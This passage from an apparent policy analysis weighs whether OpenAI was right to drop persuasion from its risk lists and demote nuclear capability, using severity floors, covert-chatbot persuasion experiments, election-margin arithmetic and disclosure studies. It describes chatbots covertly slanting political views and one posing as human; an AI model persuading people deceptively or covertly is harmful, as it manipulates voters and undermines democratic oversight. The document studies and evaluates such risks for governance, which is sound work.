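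Several of these figures are probably too high. Both experiments measured support for policies, and votes for candidates are harder to change. The open conversations also took place as part of a survey. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video advertisement's effect in a survey would remain in the real world, and the median answer was 14%. If only 14% remained here, both methods would fall far short. That estimate probably applies less well to the covert chatbot, because people used it over eight weeks and the subject came up naturally. Nobody has measured how long covert effects last, so the lower rows of the covert chatbot's column use percentages from the open conversations.

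Other assumptions could be too low. If 3 million voters used the chatbot, the covert effect would double. The election margin matters just as much, since neither method comes close to reversing a lead of 5 percentage points.

A sceptic can also object that none of this is new, because ordinary advertising changes the results of close elections too. Chen and colleagues made a deliberately cautious estimate that a month of YouTube advertisements reaching 42 million people would win 21,000 votes. They concluded in 2025 that chatbots were not a substantially greater threat than existing methods, partly because so few people would talk to one. This is a good answer to fears about open campaigns but a weaker one to fears about a chatbot's covert slant, because rivals and journalists can see an advertisement and reply to it but can't see millions of private conversations.

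### Three severity floors, three assessments

The verdict on persuasion depends heavily on what the list-maker counts as severe harm.

| Severity floor | Evidence that persuasion can cause such harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| High: thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Not classifiable | Watch list |
| Low: more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in a single incident | Possible | Watch list |
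| Institutional: covert or deceptive persuasion that could reverse a national vote | Probable | Main list |

A reversed election doesn't count toward the high floor by itself. Nobody has tested whether the wrong government would go on to start a war or mishandle a pandemic, and the manipulated result could equally put the more careful government in office. Fraud doesn't easily reach the floor either, because scammers taking $2,000 from each victim would need 100 million victims to take $200 billion.

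Persuasion still belongs on the watch list under this floor because a model at OpenAI's old Critical level, which could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, could plausibly exceed any floor. Experiments so far fall far short of showing that such a model exists, but evaluators need to notice if one is getting close.

The floor is low enough to include smaller disasters, such as a chatbot inciting a group to violence or spreading a rumour that causes a bank run. The trials with petitions and donations are limited evidence that AI can get people to act, but only when acting takes very little effort or money. There are no strong tests of whether it can get them to do something dangerous or expensive, so the grade is "possible". That grade is enough for the main list only if the harm could be far above the floor and nobody could limit it. But a persuasion campaign usually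 takes time, so others can respond, and a central bank can lend to a bank that is losing deposits.

With the institutional floor, the evidence fits the harm much better. Many large experiments show that models can change opinions, which is a strong test of capability. The eight-week experiment adds limited evidence that covert persuasion works in conditions similar to ordinary use. Together, these results support a grade of "probable". A stricter assessor might consider one covert experiment on one economic policy too little evidence and choose "possible", which would leave persuasion on the watch list.

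Incidents have so far added little evidence. The World Internet Conference report recounts that before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake video falsely claimed that candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. The platform removed the video after people reported it, and Connolly won by a wide margin.

One reason to be wary of an institutional floor is that "damage to democracy" is vague, and a company that decides which arguments are damaging gains some political power. Another is that honest campaigns also change election results, as they should. The wording in the table tries to avoid these problems by specifying a method (covert or deceptive persuasion) and a concrete outcome, so nobody has to judge which candidate deserved to win.

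The institutional floor seems right for persuasion, because floors based only on deaths and financial losses exclude the harm with the strongest evidence. The EU already counts harm to society as a whole. The resulting entry would be narrow, and its safeguards would mostly govern the developer's own conduct. Outside auditors could check the instructions and training that shape a chatbot's political answers, and the company could log every change to them. The capability threshold might be a shift of 1 percentage point in a trial of covert persuasion lasting several weeks.

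The entry would also need a finding that could take it off the main list. In the invented election, a chatbot with 1.5 million users would have to change the minds of about 0.67% of them to reverse the result. To reliably detect an effect that small, a trial would need about 90,000 people in each of two groups, or fewer if the researchers also recorded opinions beforehand. University researchers would struggle to run a trial that large, particularly over several weeks, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could do it with volunteers. If two such trials with current models ruled out an effect of that size on votes, it would be reasonable to move the entry to the watch list.

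### Whether OpenAI's removal would have passed

OpenAI left persuasion off its watch list as well as its main list, so the full test for removal applies.

The company came closest to giving a reason for removal when it said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. This claim is about the scope of the list and is defensible under the high floor. But it supports only demoting persuasion to the watch list, where a capability can stay when the evidence for severe harm is weak.

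OpenAI published no new evidence with the decision, and its earlier ratings could not have supplied the missing evidence. Chen and colleagues point out that the company's rating of its o1 model relied mainly on people's impressions of how persuasive a message was. Such impressions rarely match how much the message changes anyone's mind. Such a test could have overestimated or underestimated the danger, so it was an equally poor basis for keeping or removing the entry.

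OpenAI did publish brief reasons, and it named several measures that would take over. One was a technical standard for recording where digital content came from. Experiments on disclosure suggest that such a standard would do little against a persuasive chatbot. In one study by Chen and colleagues, some participants talked to a chatbot that called itself human and others to one that identified itself as an AI. The two were equally persuasive, and there was still no detectable difference five weeks later.

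*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosures on 60 British policy issues, chosen because chatbots had been especially persuasive on them. A simple label had only a small effect, but telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports another measure that could work across society. OpenAI was therefore right that some of the protection can come from outside the company. But it relied on neither measure in 2025, and someone running a covert campaign will not disclose that they intend to persuade.

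OpenAI also relied on its investigators, whose reports can't show how many influence operations they missed. The company could estimate this by hiring a team to run harmless mock operations and publishing the share that the investigators detect. Catching 90% within a few days would be good evidence that the risk was now being managed by other means, while catching only 10% would be a reason to restore the entry.

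Complete removal therefore fails the test under all three floors. Demotion to the watch list would have passed under the high floor, which OpenAI uses. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI's own o3 model gave a similar assessment of the company's argument and recommended making persuasion at least a Research Category. This was good advice, though one chatbot's output is only slight evidence.

### Nuclear capability

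One nuclear bomb in a city could exceed all three severity floors, so the choice of floor makes no difference here. The causal path is less certain, because a builder would still need fissile material, specialised equipment and classified knowledge. Outsiders can't fully study that path, so the public evidence is "not classifiable". The rule therefore puts nuclear capability on the watch list, which is where OpenAI moved it in 2025.

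This was a demotion, so OpenAI only had to name a ground and explain why the entry no longer qualified for the main list, and its explanation was clear enough for that. Governments also control the remaining obstacles to building a nuclear weapon better than anyone controls persuasion. They guard fissile material, and international inspectors check civilian stocks. These controls have legal force and existed long before OpenAI changed its list. No terrorist group is known to have built a nuclear weapon.

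The entry would return to the main list if a government laboratory with the right clearances found that a model gave substantial help with the classified steps. That finding would raise the evidence to "possible", which is enough for a harm this large that nobody could limit once it began. Credible evidence that fissile material had become much easier to get would also be enough. The laboratory should repeat its tests whenever OpenAI trains a substantially stronger model, and it could publish the grade without the details.

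Radiological weapons need their own assessment, because hospitals and factories use radioactive materials that are much easier to obtain than fissile ones. Even if the harm from a dirty bomb fell below the high floor, it could exceed the low one, because cleaning up a contaminated city centre could cost more than $1 billion. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it will keep developing threat models for both nuclear and radiological weapons. Separate models would let it set a different threshold for each kind of weapon.
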